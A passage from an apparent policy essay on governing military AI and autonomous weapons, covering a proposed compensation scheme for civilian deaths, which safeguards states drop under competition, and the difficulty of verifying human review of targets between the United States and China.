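States are unlikely to agree to Crootof's scheme soon. It would need the consent of the states that fight the most wars, and they would owe the most. An enemy that hides weapons in schools could make its opponent pay for the resulting harm. The payments might also be a weak incentive. At $1 million a death, Minab would have cost $156 million, a tiny part of the defence budget, and if the Treasury paid, the commanders would hardly notice. Congress could fix that by charging the payments to the command responsible. It could also start a domestic scheme without waiting for other countries.

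### Which rules would survive competition

A government under pressure will first drop the rules that delay its weapons and mostly protect other people. These include senior reviews before fielding, long tests for rare failures and, in combat where seconds decide the result, human approval of each target. The departures from the landmine treaty show that this can happen even in countries with strong courts and parliaments. Finland and its neighbours still believed that mines kill civilians, but they decided that Russia was the greater danger.

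Other rules should survive because they don't slow anyone down, so a government that drops them can't plausibly blame its rival. Compensation is paid after an attack. Recording who approved a target takes seconds if the software does it automatically, and old entries can be checked between wars.

The weakness of agreements between states is that most of them depend on what happens inside each country. A channel for sharing incidents between governments works only if companies report incidents to their own government. An exchange of testing methods needs testers, and the Pentagon has far fewer than it had in early 2025. A promise of human involvement does little if the human has 36 seconds to review a target and no authority to stop the strike. Only an auditor, a court or a congressional committee could find out whether an American officer examined a target or just clicked on it, because China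 can't check that by satellite.

American sceptics conclude from this that the United States would keep the agreement while China pretended to, because Congress and the courts might hold the Pentagon to a promise but no independent body can do the same to the PLA. This asymmetry is a good reason not to rely on unverified limits on drones. It is a weaker objection to nuclear launch rules or incident warnings, which are worth having even if the other side is careless. China's leaders may also have a reason to keep people in charge, because the Communist Party has always insisted on commanding the army and probably would not want to share that command with a machine.

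Domestic law could make an agreement more believable. If Congress required human review of targets and then held public hearings on whether officers had time for it, Chinese officials would have better evidence of American restraint than Bessent's description of a private conversation. Even if they did not reciprocate, the United States would have more reliable targeting.
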